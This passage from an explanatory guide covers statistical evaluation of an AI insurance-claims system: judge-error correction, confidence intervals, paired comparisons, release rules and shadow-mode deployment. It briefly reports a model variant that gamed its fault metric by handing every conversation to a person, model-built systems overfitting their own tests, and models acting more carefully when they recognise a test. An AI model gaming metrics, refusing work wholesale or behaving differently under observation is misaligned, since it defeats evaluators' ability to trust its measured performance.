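Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

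true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected fault rate here is (0.04 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.5 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.03/0.49 = 6.1%, or about 122 of the 2,000 letters. The judge flags 80 letters, of which 61 are faulty and about 19 are sound. The correction estimates how many letters are faulty but can't identify the 61 that the judge missed.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for random variation in both the judged and the labeled letters. In this example, the interval runs from about 1.5% to 9.4%. Judging ten times as many letters would narrow it by only about a tenth, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 260 labels. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten letters of each kind first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to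 label.

### When the correction breaks down

When faults are rare, a small error in the specificity estimate can greatly change the corrected rate. If specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.99, the corrected rate would fall from 6.1% to 2.1%. At 0.95 it would be below zero, which is impossible. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative.

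*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this problem. If 0.1% of views involve a violation and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. Pinterest therefore tunes its labeling instructions mainly to avoid false alarms. It applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the insurer's example, the false-alarm rate is a quarter of the measured rate (1% against 4%), so the correction is worth making.

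The formula's denominator, called Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates faulty letters from sound ones. With a J of 0.49, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the corrected rate by about two points, and a weaker judge magnifies errors further. A judge that never flags anything has a J of 0, so the formula can't recover the true rate. The food-ordering company had this problem in the batch where its gate failed nothing.

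Comparing two systems is riskier because a judge may grade one more accurately than the other. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used model judges to compare two language models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's. Using a single validation sample for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. An insurer that compares two versions of its system should therefore label letters from both versions.

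Handlers can also read every letter the judge flags and a random sample of the rest, which avoids having to estimate sensitivity and specificity. Suppose they find 61 faulty letters among the 80 flagged and 10 in a random sample of 320 from the 1,920 unflagged. Each sampled letter represents six unflagged letters, so the judge missed about 60 faulty letters and the total is about 121, or 6% of all letters. The weighted ratings in Chen and colleagues' study served the same purpose. This method works even if the judge has become more lenient since its last validation, but someone has to label a new sample for every test.

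### How precise are the insurer's scores?

Even with perfect graders, the 14 forbidden actions in 340 decisions give only an estimate of how often the system will break the rules. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well. If the insurer repeated the test many times with new random claims and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

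The familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 2.0% to 6.2%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. In their simulations with 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. It also fails completely when a system makes no errors, because the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

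(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For the insurer's scores, it gives:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| State accuracy | 274 of 304 (90.1%) | 86.3–93.0% |
| Correct decisions with full evidence | 240 of 274 (87.6%) | 83.2–91.0% |
| Forbidden actions | 14 of 340 (4.1%) | 2.5–6.8% |
| Abstention recall | 44 of 80 (55.0%) | 44.1–65.4% |
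| Correction recall | 39 of 66 (59.1%) | 47.0–70.1% |

The last two intervals are more than 20 points wide because few of the 400 test claims had insufficient files or wrong decisions. To get a precise figure for abstention, the insurer needs more claims with insufficient files.

These intervals account only for chance, not for graders' mistakes, wrong reference answers, or test claims that differ from those the system will receive after release.

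### The rule of three

If the insurer fixes the payment tool, repeats the test and finds no forbidden actions in 340 decisions, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.9%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^340, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/340, or 0.9%. At 20,000 decisions a year, that rate could mean about 180 forbidden actions. In general, when a test of *n* independent cases finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 decisions without an error.

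*n* includes only cases where the system could have made the error. If the system handles 70 payments above the limit without a violation, it could still commit one in about 4% of such cases.

The same caution applies to graders. The judge that checked every step of Mohammadi's support-desk runs raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, the upper limit of a two-sided interval. If 5% of real runs contained faults, the share of its flags that were correct could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

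### Related cases and repeated runs

The formulas above assume that the cases are independent. Claims from the same flooded building aren't, because the system may get them all right or all wrong. If the 340 decisions came from 68 buildings with five claims each, and results within a building had a correlation of 0.25, they would provide as much information as 340/(1 + 4 × 0.25) = 170 independent decisions. The interval for forbidden actions would then widen from 2.5–6.8% to about 2.0–8.3%.

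A cluster bootstrap accounts for such links without assuming a correlation. A program repeatedly draws whole buildings at random, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. Im drew whole tasks this way because the 2,160 conversations were 24 attempts at each of 90 tasks. The interval for the 56.2% agreement was 49.6% to 62.7%. Treating the conversations as independent would have given an interval a third as wide, about 54% to 58%. Neither method is reliable with very few clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model in that case.

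Running the same claims again adds less information than testing new ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average score as:

(variance between cases + average variance within a case / runs per case) / number of cases

More runs per task reduce only the second term. In their simulated example, 20 tasks with 20 runs each gave an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 runs as separate cases produced a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. Even an unlimited number of runs wouldn't show how the system handles tasks outside those 20.

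### Comparing two versions on the same claims

When the insurer updates its system, it should run both versions on the same claims and count the claims where their results differ. The current version gives the right response to 318 of the 400 claims (274 right decisions and 44 justified abstentions). Suppose a new version gets 330 right. If the insurer treated the tests as unrelated, the interval for the 3-point improvement would run from −2.4 to 8.4 points, which includes zero.

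The paired results can be much more informative:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 310 | 8 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 62 |

The update fixed 20 claims and broke 8. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.6% of the time if each of the 28 changes were equally likely to go either way. The interval for the improvement narrows to between 0.4 and 5.6 points. If the update had fixed 60 claims and broken 48, the average improvement would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven nearly 30% of the time. The insurer should read the broken claims in any case, because eight new wrong denials could matter more than 20 corrected letters.

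Some of these changes may be random, so *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) runs each task several times and applies McNemar's test to whether the agent succeeded in every run.

### When a system has to succeed every time

Pass^*k* is the chance that a system succeeds in all of *k* runs on the same claim. If every claim has a 90% chance of success and the runs are independent, pass^4 is 0.9⁴ = 66%. Pass^4 is higher if the chance varies between claims and the average is still 90%. For example, it is 90% if the system always gets 90% of claims right and always gets the rest wrong. It is (1 + 0.8⁴)/2 = 70% if the chance is 100% on half of the claims and 80% on the other half.

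The tester should calculate pass^*k* for each claim and then average the results. If the system got a claim right in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is the share of possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 4, 70 of the 210 possible groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 33%. Raising the success rate to the fourth power instead gives 0.8⁴ = 41%, but this method overestimates reliability on average.

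Real agents often fail the same task repeatedly. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that because runs are correlated, pass^*k* often differs from the single-run pass rate raised to the power *k*. In one category of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), the share of tasks solved on all three attempts was zero for 11 of 13 agents and at most 11% for the other two. When the system keeps failing the same claims, rerunning it and taking a majority vote won't help.

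The insurer's system will normally handle each real claim once, so its single-run success rate is the right rate for predicting how many errors it will make. Pass^*k* measures how much a householder's result depends on luck. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that inconsistent approvals and denials reduce users' trust.

Repeated runs can also expose occasional faults. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each of 500 tasks ten times and criticizes other studies for relying on a single run. If the insurer's system pays the $6,400 washing-machine claim without approval in one run out of ten, ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing the fault, compared with 10% for a single run.

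## From five scores to a release decision, and from release to live use

The insurer has scores on all five measures, but it has to make a single decision about whether to put the system into use. It can start by counting clean passes, the claims that the system handled correctly on every measure that applies:

| Step | Claims left |
|---|---|
| All claims | 400 |
| Keep the 274 right decisions and 44 justified abstentions | 318 (79.5%) |
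| Remove 34 right decisions with an unsupported material claim | 284 (71.0%) |
| Remove 8 more with a forbidden action | 276 (69.0%) |

A supplier could truthfully describe the same system as 90% accurate, because state accuracy covers only the 304 claims that the system decided on sufficient files and leaves out evidence and permission. The 69% is an estimate, with a 95% interval from about 64% to 73%.

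The count doesn't subtract the handlers' corrections. Handlers changed the conclusions of 12 correct decisions, but the reference answers show that those changes were mistakes. If a second handler confirmed another kind of fault, such as a letter that no householder could follow, the insurer would subtract that claim too.

The share of clean passes is a good summary but a poor basis for a release decision, because a wrong citation lowers it as much as an unauthorized payment does. The insurer also needs a release rule that sets in advance the conditions the scores must meet.

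### Three release rules

The simplest rule is to average the scores. Jiang and colleagues, who test the food-delivery service's customer-service model, average the percentage of simulated cases that a new version passes and the percentage of cases in which inspectors confirm no fault. The new version's average must at least match its predecessor's, so a small loss on one score can't block a larger gain on the other. Three of their five updates did worse than the previous version on one of the two scores, and in two of those three the decline was equivalent to about two or fewer of the 559 test cases.

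An average of the five scores can hide a serious fault. The insurer's system scored 90.1% for state accuracy, 87.6% for grounding, 95.9% for decisions without a forbidden action, 55.0% for abstention recall and 85.0% for conclusions that handlers left unchanged. The average is 82.7%. If the system ignored the payment limit, and 70 of the 340 decisions involved amounts above it, compliance would fall to 79.4%, but the average would fall by only 3.3 points. Abstaining on 57 of the 80 insufficient files, instead of 44, would bring the average back to 82.7%.

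A second rule sets a minimum for each measure, or a maximum for each kind of error:

| Measure | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered claims wrongly denied | At most 5% | 6.3% | Fail |
| Correct decisions with full evidence | At least 85% | 87.6% | Pass |
| Decisions with a forbidden action | At most 0.1% | 4.1% | Fail |
| Abstention recall | At least 80% | 55% | Fail |
| Over-abstention | At most 5% | 5% | Pass |

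Under this rule, good citations can't make up for unauthorized payments, and engineers can see what to fix. But small differences near a limit decide the outcome, and a good system can fail by bad luck. If it has a 90% chance of meeting each of five limits, and the results are independent, it meets all five only 59% of the time. Requiring the whole confidence interval to clear each limit gives better protection against a bad system, but it also makes good systems fail more often.

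Limits on overall rates can also miss poor performance on one group of cases. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) describes software that recommends how much an AI agent should use its tools. The software met its overall thresholds, but a replay of past interactions showed that it allowed too little tool use in 64.1% of the coding tasks that needed it. A repair cut this to 1.0% but also reduced the estimated savings from 47.2% to 34.9%. The insurer should therefore also set limits for important groups of cases, such as claims with photographed estimates.

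The third rule assigns each error a penalty and compares the totals. With the earlier penalties of 5 units for a wrong or premature decision and 1 for an abstention, the system's total is 390 units, compared with 400 for passing every claim to a person. The 390 units don't include the 14 forbidden actions. If each adds *c* units, the total is 390 + 14*c*, which exceeds 400 once *c* is above 0.71. The system therefore loses its small advantage if an unauthorized payment is as bad as one abstention.

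Of the three rules, only expected cost accounts for how much each error matters, and it can also identify a better setting. If the insurer raised the confidence cutoff so that the system decided only 70% of claims, the cost before counting forbidden actions would fall to 250 units. But this rule lets savings elsewhere offset forbidden actions. Even if all 14 forbidden actions remained and each cost 10 units, the total would be 390, below 400.

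Costs are also hard to establish. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None reported a clear dollar cost or processing time per decision, or evidence that the model's confidence was calibrated.

The insurer's best choice is to combine the second and third rules. It can set strict limits on errors that no saving would justify, such as unauthorized payments, and then choose the cheapest setting that meets those limits.

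### More abstention means more work for people

The measures also affect one another. A system that abstains on difficult claims will usually have higher state accuracy and better grounding, because it passes on the claims it would have got wrong. Lowering the insurer's coverage from 85% to 70% would roughly halve the share of decisions that are wrong or premature, but also double the number of claims passed to people, from 60 to 120. With 10,000 claims a year, there would be 3,000 referrals instead of 1,500.

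Jiang and colleagues saw an extreme version of this trade-off. They used a few hundred examples to train one variant of their model to prefer corrected responses to its own faulty ones. The variant learned to hand every conversation to a person in the first turn. Its rate of confirmed faults fell from 4.11% to 1.88%, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. A tester who looked only at the fault rate would have chosen it over the version before this training.

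Other fixes have similar side effects. Requiring a source for every material claim may lead the system to abstain when it can't find the right clause. A safeguard that blocks forbidden payments may also block permitted ones, as in the airline tests described earlier. The insurer should therefore check all the measures after each fix, including the one it expects to get worse.

### Where the limits come from

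The limits should depend on how much harm an error does, whether someone can undo it, and how many cases people have time to review.

A wrong denial can leave a family without money for repairs, so the insurer might refuse any system that makes this error more often than its own handlers do. A weak citation in a provisional letter is easier to correct, so a looser limit is reasonable as long as someone reads the letters before a decision becomes final.

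Money is hard to recover once it has been paid out. At 8,500 decisions a year, a limit of 0.1% on forbidden actions would still allow about eight. The insurer can't show that the system meets this limit, because it has only 340 test decisions and the rule of three requires 3,000. It would do better to make the payment tool reject any amount above the payment limit unless a manager has approved it, and then test the tool.

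Review capacity limits how often the system can abstain. Suppose handlers can review 2,000 of the 10,000 claims a year, and every abstention goes to a handler. If 20% of files are insufficient and the system recognizes 80% of those, it refers 1,600 of them. That leaves capacity for 400 needless referrals, or 5% of the 8,000 sufficient files. A system with perfect recall would refer all 2,000 insufficient files, leaving no capacity for needless referrals. If the insurer wants high recall and room for some needless referrals, it has to hire more handlers or let the system request missing documents itself.

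The insurer should write down these limits before the run. Someone who has already seen a recall of 55% can easily justify a minimum of 50%. In a survey of 27 companies that make AI products, reported in *AlphaEval* (2026), seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 17 had little confidence that model updates improved their products.

The engineers who improve the system should not be the only ones who test it. Srivastava and colleagues had language models build AI systems, write their own tests, and improve the systems until the test scores stopped rising. In the builds by Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers analyzed, scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on the model's own tests but only 3.2 points on cases it had never seen. Across all the models, the builders' own tests had a median of only 7.5 cases. Human engineers may write better tests, but they too can fit a system to the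 cases they have seen.

The insurer can also release part of the system. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer networks, sets out permitted tools and mandatory checks for each level of autonomy. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change a network themselves. The insurer's system could start by drafting letters for handlers, and be allowed to send letters or make payments only after it meets the limits for each.

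### Comparing the system with today's handlers

A system that makes mistakes may still be better than the process it replaces. To find out, the insurer can have handlers decide the same 400 claims without the system and score their decisions against the same reference answers. Using old decisions instead takes less work, but some of the original handlers may have worked under a different policy or with documents that the test files lack.

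The right comparison is between the whole process with the system and the whole process without it. Suppose handlers working alone reach the wrong conclusion on 44 of the 400 claims (11%). With the system, at least 39 wrong decisions remain after review. Handlers also decide the 60 claims on which the system abstained, and at the same 11% error rate they would get about seven wrong. The total is at least about 46, roughly the same as without the system.

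A faster or cheaper system can be worth releasing even if it is only as accurate as the one it replaces. Jiang and colleagues' latest model scored 96.07 on their combined measure, compared with 96.10 for the commercial model it was meant to replace, and a complete replacement would cut the cost per order by 70.5%. The insurer's saving depends on how long reviews take. If handlers need as long to check a letter as to decide the claim themselves, the system saves no time on the claims it decides.

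### Why every change needs a new test

A change that improves one measure can damage another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested several additions to the instructions of two small language models. Each model attempted 30 cases in each of three tasks. The results for one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, were:

| Cases passed | Original instructions | With general rules added | With an improved system prompt |
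|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data in a fixed format | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answering with citations | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Following instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Total (of 90) | 50 | 48 | 65 |

The improved system prompt clearly raised the total, but the model passed ten fewer citation cases. The general rules hardly changed the total but cut the citation score by almost two-thirds. The other model, Llama 3 8B, did slightly better on citations with the same rules, so one model's result doesn't predict another's. Commey also tried explicitly telling the models to keep to the sources and the required format, but both still passed fewer citation cases than with the original instructions.

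These models are small and old, and Commey built many of the cases from templates. The citation test looked for citation markers and expected words, but didn't check whether evidence supported the answer. Most of the smaller differences could be chance. The fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance, and it shows why an insurer shouldn't assume that a general improvement preserves grounding.

The insurer should therefore rerun the full test whenever it changes the model, instructions, tools, document search or policy. It can run a few cases first to catch obvious failures. When Jiang and colleagues trained a version of their model to imitate corrected responses, it began making tool calls continuously, and a single test case was enough to reject it.

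Rerunning the full test set is expensive, and a smaller set is sometimes enough. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied 574 past test runs of a data-analysis agent. A method that adaptively chose 200 questions, 38.5% of the full set, estimated the overall score to within about one percentage point on average. That is accurate enough for daily development. But 38.5% of the insurer's claims would include only about five of the 14 forbidden actions and 31 of the 80 insufficient files, so the insurer still needs to run the full set before a release.

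### What known cases leave out

Even a system that meets every limit may do worse in live use. Five differences matter most:

- **New kinds of claim.** A new type of heating system may fail in a way that appears in none of the 400 files.
- **Changed policies.** If the insurer starts to cover slow leaks, some reference answers become wrong overnight. Jiang and colleagues generate a new test from each revised policy and use the same cases for every version they compare. They don't treat scores from different policy versions as a controlled comparison.
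- **People who adapt.** Once plumbers notice that the system pays when a report contains the word "sudden", more reports may contain it.
- **Models that recognize a test.** If the test files look different from live ones, a model may behave more carefully in the test. Using the same file format and instructions as in live use makes this less likely but can't rule it out.
- **Hurried reviewers.** Handlers found 59% of the wrong conclusions in the test. If they found only 40% on a busy day, about 40 of the 66 errors would remain instead of 27.

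*TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, gives interrupted work and incomplete patient information as two more reasons why offline results can substantially overestimate reliability in a clinic.

### Silent running on live cases

The next step is silent running, also known as shadow mode. The system processes live cases as they arrive, but nobody sees or acts on its output. The insurer could do this as follows:

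1. Freeze the version that passed the offline test and send it a copy of every new claim.
2. Block its letters and payments, and hide its output from the handlers.
3. Let handlers decide the claims as usual.
4. Have experts judge every claim on which the system and the handlers disagree, and a random sample of those on which they agree.
5. Compare the results with the offline scores, measure by measure and slice by slice.

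The sample in the fourth step matters because the system and the handlers can make the same mistake. The insurer can estimate the total number of errors by weighting those in the sample, as it did for uncorrected decisions.

Silent running uses cases that can't have influenced the system's development. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* describes a silent trial of a lung-cancer test on slides that didn't exist when the researchers finalized the model. Silent running also tests whether the necessary data arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make a system unusable, according to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*. A British study, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran an X-ray tool silently and used the results to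 choose its settings and prepare its safety documents.

Silent running can't show how the system affects people, because nobody acts on the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that silent running can't directly establish savings in doctors' time. The insurer also won't learn whether handlers would have caught the system's errors, or how householders would have answered its questions.

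### When offline and live results disagree

Jiang and colleagues provide a rare comparison of offline scores with live results. Theirs was a live trial, not silent running. Six successive versions of their model each served some of the customers while the older commercial model served the rest. The table gives each version's combined offline score and the difference in customer satisfaction, measured as the share of ratings with four or five stars:

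| Version | Offline score | Satisfaction compared with the commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.29 | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 94.39 | −8.0 points |
| V2 | 94.93 | −4.9 points |
| V3 | 95.42 | −3.1 points |
| V4 | 95.53 | +0.3 points |
| V5 | 96.07 | +1.7 points |

Across all six versions, higher offline scores went with better live results. But the first update raised the offline score while the satisfaction gap widened. V1 had fewer confirmed faults offline than the commercial model (4.35% against 4.60%), yet its satisfaction rate was eight points lower. An insurer that relied on the offline fault rate alone would have expected V1 to do slightly better.

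Few customers left ratings, so some of these swings may be due to chance. The small leads of V4 and V5 are not statistically significant. Satisfaction also isn't the same as correctness, since a customer may give one star because the agent rightly refused a refund or because the meal was late. The comparison is good evidence that offline progress can carry over to live use, but weak evidence about how much improvement to expect from a single update.

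After silent running, the insurer can give the system a small share of live claims. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests about 10%, with an automatic return to the old version if results get worse. The paper also warns that a fix can do well on a curated test set and fail on unusual real documents. Returning to the old version stops new errors but doesn't recover money the insurer has already paid, so the first live claims should be ones where a handler can still reverse the decision.

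Checks have to continue after release. According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest compares its content-labeling model with the majority vote of three human labelers before launching a measurement, then keeps checking random samples. When the measured rate of violations jumps, the model labels the same items again, and experts review the flagged items that affect the rate most before anyone accepts the increase as real. An insurer that sees a sudden rise in forbidden actions should likewise check both the grader and the system.

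### Legal duties in late 2026

The AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including the logging rules mentioned earlier, don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use on those dates generally come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. An insurer in the EU therefore has to establish whether either annex covers its system.
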